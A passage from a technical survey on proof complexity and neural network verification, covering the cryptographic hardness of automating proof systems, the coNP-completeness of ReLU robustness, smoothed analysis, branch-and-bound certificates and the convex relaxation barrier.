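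Bonet, Pitassi and Raz credit Impagliazzo with observing that every automatable system has this property, provided that substituting values into a proof does not make it much longer. Let s be the size of the shortest refutation of the whole formula. Given α, we run the automating algorithm on A(x, α) for as long as it could need if a refutation of size about s existed. If it finds a refutation, A(x, α) is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, B(y, α) is unsatisfiable, because if it had a satisfying assignment, substituting that assignment and α into the refutation of the whole formula would make B true and leave a refutation of A(x, α) of about the same size, which the algorithm would have found.

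The same procedure works if the algorithm returns proofs in another system, so a system without feasible interpolation is not even weakly automatable.

Krajíček and Pudlák (1995), in *Some consequences of cryptographical conjectures for S^1_2 and EF*, used the RSA cryptosystem to show that Extended Frege probably lacks feasible interpolation. RSA encrypts a number x by raising it to a public power modulo a public number. With power 3 and modulus 33, 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 10 · 33 + 13. Let A state that x encrypts to z and is even, and let B state that y encrypts to z and is odd. A and B cannot both hold, because different numbers have different encryptions, and Krajíček and Pudlák found short Extended Frege proofs of this. With feasible interpolation, a small circuit could then determine from z = 13 that A is unsatisfiable, so the secret number is odd. The same method would recover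 the other binary digits of 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the circuits would grow only polynomially with key length, so Extended Frege is not automatable unless RSA is insecure.

The argument needs a code that is simple enough for the proof system to handle. RSA depends on modular exponentiation, which researchers believe is beyond the constant-depth circuits with threshold gates that form the lines of TC⁰-Frege. (A threshold gate tests whether at least k of its inputs are true.) Bonet, Pitassi and Raz therefore turned to the Diffie–Hellman protocol. Two parties agree on a base g and a modulus, publish X = gᵃ and Y = gᵇ, and use gᵃᵇ as their secret key. Here A states that some a and b produce X and Y and a key whose last bit is 0, and B states that some c and d produce X and Y and a key whose last bit is 1. They contradict each other because

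gᵃᵇ = Yᵃ = (gᵈ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵈ = Xᵈ = gᶜᵈ.

Most of the work was giving polynomial-size TC⁰-Frege proofs of the elementary arithmetic facts behind this line. Therefore, neither TC⁰-Frege nor any stronger system is automatable unless there is an efficient way to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

Bonet, Domingo and colleagues extended the result to constant-depth Frege without threshold gates by applying the Diffie–Hellman formula to shorter numbers, whose length m is only a power of log n. For numbers this short, constant-depth formulas of size polynomial in n can do the counting that threshold gates would do. An algorithm that automates the system in time polynomial in n could then break keys of length m in time subexponential in m, so this version needs the stronger assumption that no subexponential attack on Diffie–Hellman exists.

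Shor's algorithm factors numbers efficiently on a quantum computer, so none of these results rules out quantum provers. Arteche, Carenini and Gray (2024) proved in *Quantum Automating TC0-Frege Is LWE-Hard* that if a polynomial-time quantum algorithm weakly automates TC⁰-Frege, then a quantum computer can solve the Learning with Errors problem in polynomial time. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on this problem being hard. The task is to recover a secret vector x from a public matrix A and the vector Ax + ε, where ε is a small random error and the arithmetic is modular. If the quantum algorithm instead weakly automates constant-depth Frege, then a quantum computer can solve the problem in subexponential time.

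One argument shows that Diffie–Hellman keys are unique, but each matrix A may need its own proof that the secret is unique, a difficulty their proof had to overcome. For most matrices such a proof exists, and it contains a short basis of a related lattice. Anyone who knows that basis can also decrypt. Arteche, Carenini and Gray remark that one can think of the automating algorithm as extracting this secret key from a proof.

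The cryptographic method cannot work for Resolution or Cutting Planes. Both have *feasible interpolation*, as *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) recounts, so an attacker learns only what was already easy to compute. For strong systems, the method relies on assumptions about particular codes, which are stronger than P ≠ NP. Replacing them with P ≠ NP will take a different idea. The lattice problems that support Learning with Errors are unlikely to be NP-hard, because at the relevant level of approximation they are in both NP and coNP.

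### Provers and learners

An automating algorithm for a strong system might also make it possible to learn unknown functions. *Learning algorithms versus automatability of Frege systems* (Pich and Santhanam, 2021) considers a learner that can query a function f on any inputs. If f has a small circuit, the learner must output a circuit that agrees with f on noticeably more than half of all inputs, counting every input equally. Training a network on photographs is a different task, because some inputs are far more likely than others.

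Pich and Santhanam consider a proof system P that simulates Extended Frege and has short proofs that some function h has no polynomial-size circuits. They show that if P is automatable, then circuits of subexponential size can learn every function that has polynomial-size circuits. Their argument starts from an older one by Razborov and Krajíček. For any function f, the function f ⊕ h differs from f exactly where h is 1. f and f ⊕ h cannot both have small circuits, because combining the circuits would give a small one for h. The statements "x is a small circuit for f" and "y is a small circuit for f ⊕ h" therefore contradict each other, and feasible interpolation gives an efficient way to tell which of the two functions is hard. Carmosino and colleagues had already shown how to turn such a test into a learning algorithm.

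Nobody knows how to go from a learner back to a prover in general. To get an equivalence, Pich and Santhanam place more conditions on P. It must simulate a system called WF, which is Extended Frege plus a form of the pigeonhole principle, and have some basic properties of standard proof systems. It must also have short proofs that some function h on n bits is very hard to approximate, in the sense that every circuit of size 2^(n/4) gets at least a fraction 1/2 − 2^(−n/4) of the inputs wrong. Under these conditions, the following are equivalent:

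- P has short proofs that circuits of size 2^(n^o(1)) can learn all polynomial-size circuits;
- P has short proofs that some circuits automate P on formulas stating that a function has no polynomial-size circuit.

Both statements are about what P can prove. The automation in the second covers only formulas about circuit size, and its time limit depends on the shortest proof of a stronger statement, that larger circuits cannot even approximate the function. The condition on h is also a strong assumption, because nobody has proved a lower bound that strong for an explicit function. But if such bounds have short proofs, anyone who believes that strong pseudorandom generators exist has another reason to doubt that P is automatable, because learners this powerful would break those generators.

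### Why the Resolution argument does not extend

Atserias and Müller's formula REF(F, s), which states that F has a Resolution refutation of length s, can still be used to test stronger systems. The Proof Analysis Problem for a system Q takes as input a formula F, a length s and a Q-refutation of REF(F, s), which proves that F has no Resolution refutation of length s. The task is to decide whether F is satisfiable. If it is, the lower bound on refutation length is trivial, because a satisfiable formula has no refutation.

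Suppose that, for a proof system at least as strong as Resolution, it is easy to decide whether F is satisfiable when given a refutation of REF(F, s) in that system. Then automating the system is NP-hard. As with Resolution, one runs the automating algorithm on REF(F, s). If no refutation appears in time, F is unsatisfiable. If one does appear, analyzing it shows whether F is satisfiable. For Resolution the analysis is trivial, because only satisfiable formulas lead to short refutations. This formulation raised the hope that one could prove stronger systems NP-hard to automate without first proving lower bounds for them.

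*The Proof Analysis Problem* shows that this hope fails for Extended Frege, where the problem is NP-complete. The proof again uses the pigeonhole principle. Given any formula F, it constructs "F or PHP", where PHP is the pigeonhole clauses in fresh variables. This formula is satisfiable exactly when F is. Extended Frege has short proofs of Haken's theorem that PHP has no short Resolution refutation, and these can be extended by cases to show the same for "F or PHP". If F is satisfiable, "F or PHP" has no refutation because Resolution is sound. If F is unsatisfiable, fixing the variables of F in any refutation of "F or PHP" gives a refutation of PHP that is at most as long, so the original refutation cannot be short.

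One can write this proof in polynomial time without knowing whether F is satisfiable. An efficient algorithm therefore cannot use the proof to decide whether F is satisfiable, unless P = NP. The proof also removes the gap that Atserias and Müller relied on, because satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas now both lead to short proofs.

Arteche and colleagues later extended the obstacle to constant-depth Frege by proving that the Proof Analysis Problem is NP-hard for every system that simulates depth-2 Frege, where Resolution counts as depth 0. Their reduction takes quasi-polynomial time because their constant-depth proofs of Haken's theorem have quasi-polynomial size.

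Earlier constant-depth proofs by Li, Li and Ren were not suitable for the reduction because they dealt with formulas about refutations of exponential length. These formulas are themselves exponentially large, so a proof whose size is polynomial in the formula's size is long enough to check every case by brute force. The reduction needs formulas about refutations of length nᵏ, which are far smaller. Arteche and colleagues obtained them by restricting the large pigeonhole formula to an exponentially smaller one, which required some extra depth.

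This means that a proof that constant-depth Frege is NP-hard to automate will need another method, or formulas about refutations in a system stronger than Resolution. It does not make constant-depth Frege easier to automate.

The same paper shows that formulas about Resolution are already as hard as any others, up to quasi-polynomial factors. If a constant-depth Frege system of sufficient depth is automatable in quasi-polynomial time on REF formulas, then it is automatable in quasi-polynomial time on all CNF formulas. (The precise result covers every depth d ≥ 3, with one extra layer of connectives that have very few inputs.)

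To refute a formula G, the prover searches for a refutation of REF(REF(G)), which amounts to a proof that REF(G) has no short Resolution refutation. If G has a short refutation in the system, so does REF(REF(G)), because the system has quasi-polynomial-size proofs of the Atserias–Müller lower bound. The prover can then convert the refutation it finds into one of G. Pudlák's construction turns any satisfying assignment of G into a short Resolution refutation of REF(G), so a proof that REF(G) has no such refutation also shows that G is unsatisfiable. Proof search can thus be as hard on a narrow family of formulas as on formulas in general, though nobody has shown this for formulas about trained networks.

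### What carries over to Lean

To apply these results to Lean, we can use it as a propositional proof system, in which a proof of a tautology φ is a Lean proof that every assignment makes φ true. Pich and Santhanam treat set theory in a similar way. We have to assume that Lean is sound. We also have to count the checker's steps as part of a proof's size, because a very short Lean proof can take a very long time to check.

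Lean can imitate each rule of Frege with a simple theorem, and it allows definitions, so its shortest proofs of tautologies are at most polynomially longer than those of Extended Frege. They can also be much shorter. For example, one Lean proof by induction establishes the pigeonhole principle for every n, while a propositional system needs a separate proof for each n.

Since Lean simulates TC⁰-Frege, the cryptographic results apply to it. Unless Blum integers are easy to factor, every prover that runs in time polynomial in the size of the statement plus its shortest Lean proof fails on some tautologies. The hard statements identified by these results are about encrypted numbers. The results do not imply that any particular theorem is hard to prove, or that the theorems mathematicians care about are hard on average.

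A simpler argument, which assumes only P ≠ NP, rules out a prover that automates all of Lean. Lean can state that a formula F has a satisfying assignment. If the statement is true, it has a short proof that gives the assignment, and if it is false, it has no proof. A prover that automated all of Lean could therefore decide in polynomial time whether F is satisfiable. But this argument uses statements that something exists, such as an input that breaks a network. Robustness is a statement about every input, and for statements of that kind the evidence against automating Lean rests on cryptographic assumptions.

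We can build a network for which this evidence matters. Given an RSA key and an encrypted number z, the network reads the bits of x and raises an alarm exactly when x is even and encrypts to z. ReLU units can do this because, for bits a and b, max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b" and 1 − a computes "not a". If the number encrypted as z is odd, no string of bits raises the alarm. A short proof of this gives the secret number and shows that no other number has the same encryption. A prover that automated Lean would find a proof in polynomial time whenever the secret number is odd, and could find none when it is even, so it would reveal the number's last bit. Similar networks would reveal the other bits, so such a prover would break RSA. However, the network is hand-built, and the argument gives no reason to think that training would produce one like it.

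## Deciding whether a network is robust is hard

A verifier has to decide whether some permitted input makes the network fail. This problem is hard in itself, so a verifier faces it even if it doesn't search for Resolution refutations or Lean proofs.

### From formulas to networks

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

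y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

However, inputs are real numbers, and linear inequalities can confine x to the interval from 0 to 1 but not to just the values 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to keep x within a small ε of 0 or 1 by having the network also compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. If all inputs are ½, for example, every clause gets the value 1, because three halves add up to more than 1. The network would accept this input even if the formula were unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead require max(0, ½ − x) + max(0,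 x − ½) − ½ to equal 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard if every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number, whatever those two numbers are.

Verification remains hard in the worst case even when the input region is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is hard for one hidden layer and one output on every input set that contains a small ball around some point. The scaling of ReLU networks helps explain why. A network f without biases satisfies f(λx) = λf(x) for every λ > 0, so if its output is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Biases can then move the origin to any other point.

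### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction in which the network's maximum output has a simple meaning. Take a formula with m clauses of three literals each, and give every variable an input between 0 and 1. A literal has the value x, or 1 − x if it is negated. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

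- for each literal, a unit max(0, v − ½), where v is the literal's value, with output weight 2/3;
- one overflow unit max(0, L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three values, with output weight −1.

The output g(x) is the weighted sum over all clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, each true literal contributes 2/3 × ½ = 1/3, and the overflow unit takes back any excess:

| True literals in the clause | Literal units | Overflow unit | Total |
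|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause thus adds 1/3 no matter how many of its literals are true. If an assignment leaves u clauses false, the output is (m − u)/3.

We also have to show that fractional inputs cannot do better. Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let V be the sum of these distances over all 3m places where a variable occurs in the formula. Because max(0, t) = (|t| + t)/2, the output simplifies to

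g(x) = −V/3 + Σ min(L, 1/3),

where the sum runs over the clauses. Now round every xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. A clause that the rounded assignment satisfies adds at most 1/3 to g(x). In a clause that it leaves false, the value of each literal is just the distance δ of its variable, so the clause adds at most a third of its three distances. The same distances also occur in V, so the term −V/3 cancels everything that the false clauses add. It follows that g(x) is at most (m − u)/3, which is the output at the rounded point. The maximum over all inputs is therefore

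max g = (m − u*)/3,

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

The eight possible clauses on three variables, from x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ to ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, form a small unsatisfiable formula. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the 32-ReLU network has a maximum of 7/3. If we replace x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ with a second copy of ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, setting all variables to false satisfies all eight clauses, and the maximum rises to 8/3.

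We can turn the problem of telling these two cases apart into a question about local robustness by adding a second class whose score is always 5/2. At the center of the cube, where every input is ½, g is −4/3, so the network chooses the second class. The cube contains exactly the inputs within ε = ½ of its center. For the first formula, g never exceeds 7/3, so the decision is robust, while for the second formula the input (0, 0, 0) changes it. For a formula with m clauses, a constant score of (m − ½)/3 works. A polynomial-time test for local robustness would therefore decide 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

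### Robust networks without short proofs

The reduction maps unsatisfiable formulas to robust networks. Since unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, deciding robustness is coNP-hard. The problem is also in coNP, because a list of active ReLUs certifies that a network is not robust, so it is coNP-complete.

This also limits how short proofs can be. If some proof system had a polynomial-size proof of robustness for every robust network, the proof for a formula's network would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, every proof system lacks short proofs for some robust networks. These networks can be as simple as Soltanalian's, with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden unit and small fractions as weights.

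*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the case splits behind a verifier's proof can form a tree exponentially large in the number of neurons. If NP ≠ coNP, no change of proof format can keep proofs polynomial in size for every robust network. P ≠ NP alone would not give this conclusion, which concerns infinite families of networks. Any single robust network has a short proof in some proof system, because one can add the network's robustness as an axiom, so different systems may fail on different networks.

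### Approximate answers

A verifier could estimate a network's robustness instead of computing it exactly. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change to a given input that alters the decision. A program that certifies a smaller radius r is still sound, but it underestimates r₀ by a factor of r₀/r.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures the size of a change as the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this ratio to be (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons. Here o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows, and ln n is about 9.2 when n is 10,000. The proof starts from Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible, which is hard to approximate to within the same factor.

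The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but particular networks may allow much better estimates. On small networks, the fast algorithms in the same paper certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact ones.

Estimating the maximum output is harder still. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The difficulty is telling a maximum of zero from a positive one. Even an estimate within a factor of a million must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it shows whether the output is ever positive.

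### Few inputs and narrow layers

The reductions from 3-SAT need one input per variable, but some real networks have only a few inputs. With d inputs, the n units of the first hidden layer divide the input space into at most about nᵈ regions, and each further layer can multiply that number by nᵈ again. A verifier can go through the regions and solve a linear program in each. With h hidden layers, this takes time n^(hd) times a polynomial, which is polynomial when h and d are fixed.

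The exponent makes this impractical for all but the smallest networks. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹ regions. A fixed-parameter algorithm would be better, because d would not appear in the exponent of n.

Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, even for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colors and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each color, that are all connected to each other. The network has only k inputs, and each input selects a node of one color. The node labels are numbers from a Sidon set, a set in which all sums of two elements differ, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes, and one hidden layer can check whether an edge connects them. The maximum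 output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the k connected nodes exist and at least 1 lower if they do not.

This makes verification W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for networks with one hidden layer, and W[h]-hard for networks with h hidden layers. These classes form a hierarchy, and researchers believe that problems hard for any of them have no fixed-parameter algorithms. Froese and colleagues also proved that going through all the regions is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT on n variables takes time exponential in n, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

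Two coNP-complete problems about a ReLU layer can differ greatly in difficulty when the input dimension d is small. Deciding whether a layer is injective (never sends two inputs to the same output) is also coNP-complete, but in 2024 Froese and colleagues found an algorithm for it that takes time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial.

Froese and colleagues (2025) show that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input if the number of layers is unlimited. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove a similar result for narrow layers in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. Deciding whether some input in a box produces an output in a given region is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer.

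### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so perhaps they are hard to verify only because of exact coincidences that a little noise would destroy. Spielman and Teng used this idea, known as smoothed analysis, to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice although it can take exponential time. An adversary picks the worst possible instance, and the analysis measures the average running time over small random perturbations of its numbers.

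Soltanalian applied the idea to verification. An adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to every weight and bias. The noisy values are clipped to the interval from −2 to 2 and rounded to finitely many binary digits, so that an exact answer still makes sense. Soltanalian proved that, even at the fixed noise level σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, unless BPP contains all of NP. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3.

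The proof uses the clause-counting network and a theorem of Håstad's, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most m/3 − m/30 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

Noise in one parameter shifts the output by at most the size of the noise times a constant for that parameter, and these constants add up to at most 23m. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, the noise averages about 0.0004 in size, so the bound on the total shift averages roughly 0.009m. This is smaller than the margin at every network size, because both grow in proportion to m. The probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem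 with high probability.

This argument depends on the large gap between the two cases. If only one clause is false, the margin stays fixed while the total effect of the noise grows with the network. Soltanalian tested this on networks built from up to 128 copies of the eight-clause formula. The noise level at which the bound preserved the answer half the time stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contained a false clause, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.000008 when only one did.

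The proof would still work if the verifier ran out of time on a quarter of the noisy copies of each network. But it does require the verifier to handle every base network, and these encode 3-SAT formulas. The proof does not cover networks trained on data. Soltanalian says so explicitly, and mentions margins produced by training among the properties that could still allow a polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem does exclude the simple explanation that verification becomes easy as soon as the weights are slightly random.

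### Smooth activations

Many networks use smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of ReLU. The sigmoid's graph has no straight pieces, so fixing the state of each unit no longer turns the problem into a linear program, and it is unclear whether any algorithm can always decide if such a network is robust.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem (2023)* connects this to a famous open problem in logic. Tarski gave an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and quantifiers. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists when the statements can also use the exponential function. The paper proves that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units is decidable if and only if the theory with the exponential function is. If that theory is decidable, then so is verification,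 because verification questions can be translated into it. For example, the sigmoid is y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is already a statement in the theory. *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

The difficulty comes from demanding exact answers near the boundary. Bournez and colleagues consider a version with a tolerance δ, in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. It may give either answer in between. This version is NP-complete for all common smooth activations, including GELU, even for networks with at most six units per layer. With a tolerance, a problem that might be undecidable thus becomes as hard as its ReLU version. Networks that run in finite precision avoid undecidability because they have only finitely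 many possible inputs, but trying them all is infeasible.

### Repeated use and unbounded inputs

Undecidability does arise for ReLU networks that run repeatedly, taking each output as the next input. A controller that steers a vehicle works roughly this way. Bournez and colleagues show that a network with four units per layer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They encode the machine's tape as a real number in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits allows a continuous function to read them. Most points in a box do not encode a tape, so if the simulation reads an invalid digit, one of the four coordinates permanently flags that input.

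The difficulty of deciding whether the system reaches a given region then depends on the time limit. With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if T is at most the length of the problem description. If T is written in binary, so that a few digits can represent a very large number, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

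*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results of this kind, namely that formal certification of AI alignment over open-ended inputs is impossible. It argues that a verifier can be any two of sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time), but that two independent barriers prevent it from being all three.

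The second barrier, which Agarwal calls statistical, is supposed to remain even if P = NP. A polynomial-time verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of inputs there are an aligned and a misaligned system that agree on all of them. This argument is valid for an evaluator who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. But under Agarwal's definition the verifier receives the system itself, and a verifier that reads the weights is not limited in this way. In the paper's own example, the system outputs 1 when x > θ and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier can settle every case by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05, which no finite set of test inputs can do.

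If P = NP, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a ReLU network meets a linear specification on all inputs, bounded or not. That algorithm would be a sound, complete and tractable verifier that reads the network's weights. Proving the statistical barrier for such verifiers would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which the theorem's argument about finite sets of inputs does not do.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 on a square. A fast method that passes intervals through the layers certified up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive on anything larger. This result reflects the looseness of the method, though Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 regions, so 529 small linear programs would settle the question exactly. The property might also be false,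 since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The first barrier rests on the hardness theorems. Unless P = NP, no verifier is sound, complete and tractable for all ReLU networks, and for Turing-complete systems no algorithm decides any nontrivial property of what they compute. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models, with fixed context windows and finite precision, are not Turing-complete in the required sense, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Both results concern procedures that must handle every system in a class. They do not show that any particular system lacks a certificate, or that developers could not build systems with verification in mind. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program in a Turing-complete language ever prints a given word, yet people routinely prove such facts about individual programs.

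## A verifier's run read as a proof

Verifiers often prove robustness for individual networks, and most of them use branch and bound. The verifier first tries to bound the output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable neuron, a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative within the region, and treats the two signs as separate cases. A successful run produces a tree of cases with a short calculation at the end of every branch. This tree is a proof in Cook and Reckhow's sense, so we can apply the theory of proof search to it.

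### A proof with three leaves

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The claim is that y ≤ 2. The two neurons have inputs a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and outputs p and q, respectively.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each quantity. Since a and b lie between −2 and 2, p and q are each at most 2, so y ≤ 4. This ignores that a and b can't both be 2.

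The triangle relaxation does better. If a neuron's input s ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, the graph of z = ReLU(s) consists of two line segments, and the smallest convex region that contains them is the triangle

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L).

In the example L = −2 and U = 2, so p ≤ a/2 + 1 and q ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding these gives y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. No combination of the relaxed constraints proves a bound below 3, because they allow p = q = 3/2 at (1, 0), where the true outputs are both 1.

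The verifier now splits on the sign of a. The case a ≤ 0 closes immediately, but for a ≥ 0 the bound is still 3, so it also splits on the sign of b:

| Case | Outputs | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | p = 0, q ≤ b/2 + 1 | y ≤ b/2 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | p = a, q = 0 | y = a ≤ 2 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | p = a, q = b | y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |

Two neurons have four sign patterns, but the tree has only three leaves because the relaxation handles the first case without a split on the sign of b.

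Each leaf can carry a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic. Suppose that some input violates the claim, so that y ≥ 2 + δ for some δ > 0. In the last case, we multiply the following inequalities by the numbers on the right and add them up:

- y − p − q ≤ 0 (× 1)
- p − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 (× 1)
- q − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 (× 1)
- x₁ ≤ 1 (× 2)
- −y ≤ −2 − δ (× 1)

All variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ −δ, which is false. The multipliers (1, 1, 1, 2, 1) are a Farkas certificate. A Farkas certificate for a system Av ≤ c is a vector f of non-negative numbers with fᵀA = 0 and fᵀc < 0. By Farkas's lemma, one exists whenever the system has no solution. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that tests these conditions in exact rational arithmetic. It also proves that d + 1 nonzero multipliers are always enough for d variables.

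### Trees, clauses and the choice of neuron

Isac and colleagues describe a working verifier's proofs as trees, with a split at each internal node and a Farkas vector at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split covers both signs and that every vector yields a contradiction. The format is sound, and it is complete because the network is linear once all signs are fixed. It is tree-like, so what the verifier derives in one branch is not available in another.

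The size of the tree depends on the order of the splits. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and uses the estimates to choose a neuron. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make the choice, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) stresses that good splits make far more progress than bad ones. All of these heuristics look for a small tree with no guarantee that one exists.

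Some verifiers also reuse what they derive. Each closed leaf rules out a combination of signs, and we can write this as a clause. Let A mean that the first neuron of the example is active and B that the second is. The three leaves give the clauses A, ¬A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ ¬B, and two Resolution steps derive the empty clause from them. NeuralSAT, the verifier in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), learns new clauses by Resolution. *PICID* (2025) extracts shorter clauses by checking which signs the proof at a leaf used, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries learned conflicts over to related queries. A run of such a verifier is a Resolution proof about the signs of neurons, with starting clauses that come from linear programming.

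### The convex relaxation barrier

Most fast verifiers replace each activation function with a convex region and then bound the output over all the points the regions allow. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large class of these methods, which relax each neuron separately, can't prove a tighter bound than the one given by the tightest convex region for each neuron. For a ReLU, that region is the triangle. Methods that solve the dual optimization problem face the same limit. In the example, none of these methods can prove a bound below 3 without splitting.

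Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing this optimal bound for image classifiers, and it was only slightly better than the bound from an existing fast method. The smallest change for which an attack found a misclassified input was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius the optimal bound certified. Part of that gap could be due to the attack missing closer inputs. But the relaxation also left a much larger share of images without a robustness proof than exact verifiers did.

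Splitting gets past the barrier but can take a lot of computation. With m copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, the claim becomes that the outputs sum to at most 2m. Under the relaxation, each copy's output can reach 3 until the verifier has fixed one of its neurons as inactive or both as active. In each copy, the output can reach 2 under three sign patterns: only the first neuron active, only the second, or both. Across all m copies, these patterns can be combined in 3ᵐ ways.

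A Farkas certificate that covers such a choice has no slack, so it must use enough signs to bring every copy down to 2. The signs that do this for one pattern contradict the other two patterns, so a certificate covers only one of the 3ᵐ choices. The proof therefore needs at least 3ᵐ certificates, even with clause learning. With 30 copies, which use only 60 neurons, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ certificates. This bound assumes that the verifier computes each neuron's range from the input box and the signs it has fixed. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) proves a similar bound for integer programs, where m independent blocks can force a branch-and-bound tree to have at least 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 nodes.

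### Constraints on several neurons

A constraint on both neurons at once avoids this explosion. The conditions −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 are equivalent to |a| + |b| ≤ 2. Also, p ≤ |a| and q ≤ |b|, so p + q ≤ 2, as claimed. With m copies, m such inequalities prove the bound without any splits. A verifier that has to prove each inequality separately by cases still needs only three leaves per copy, or 90 for 30 copies. The proof is shorter because the verifier can state and use a lemma about part of the network.

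A multi-neuron relaxation is a systematic way to find such inequalities. The k-ReLU method, explained in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021), computes the joint convex hull of up to k unstable neurons.

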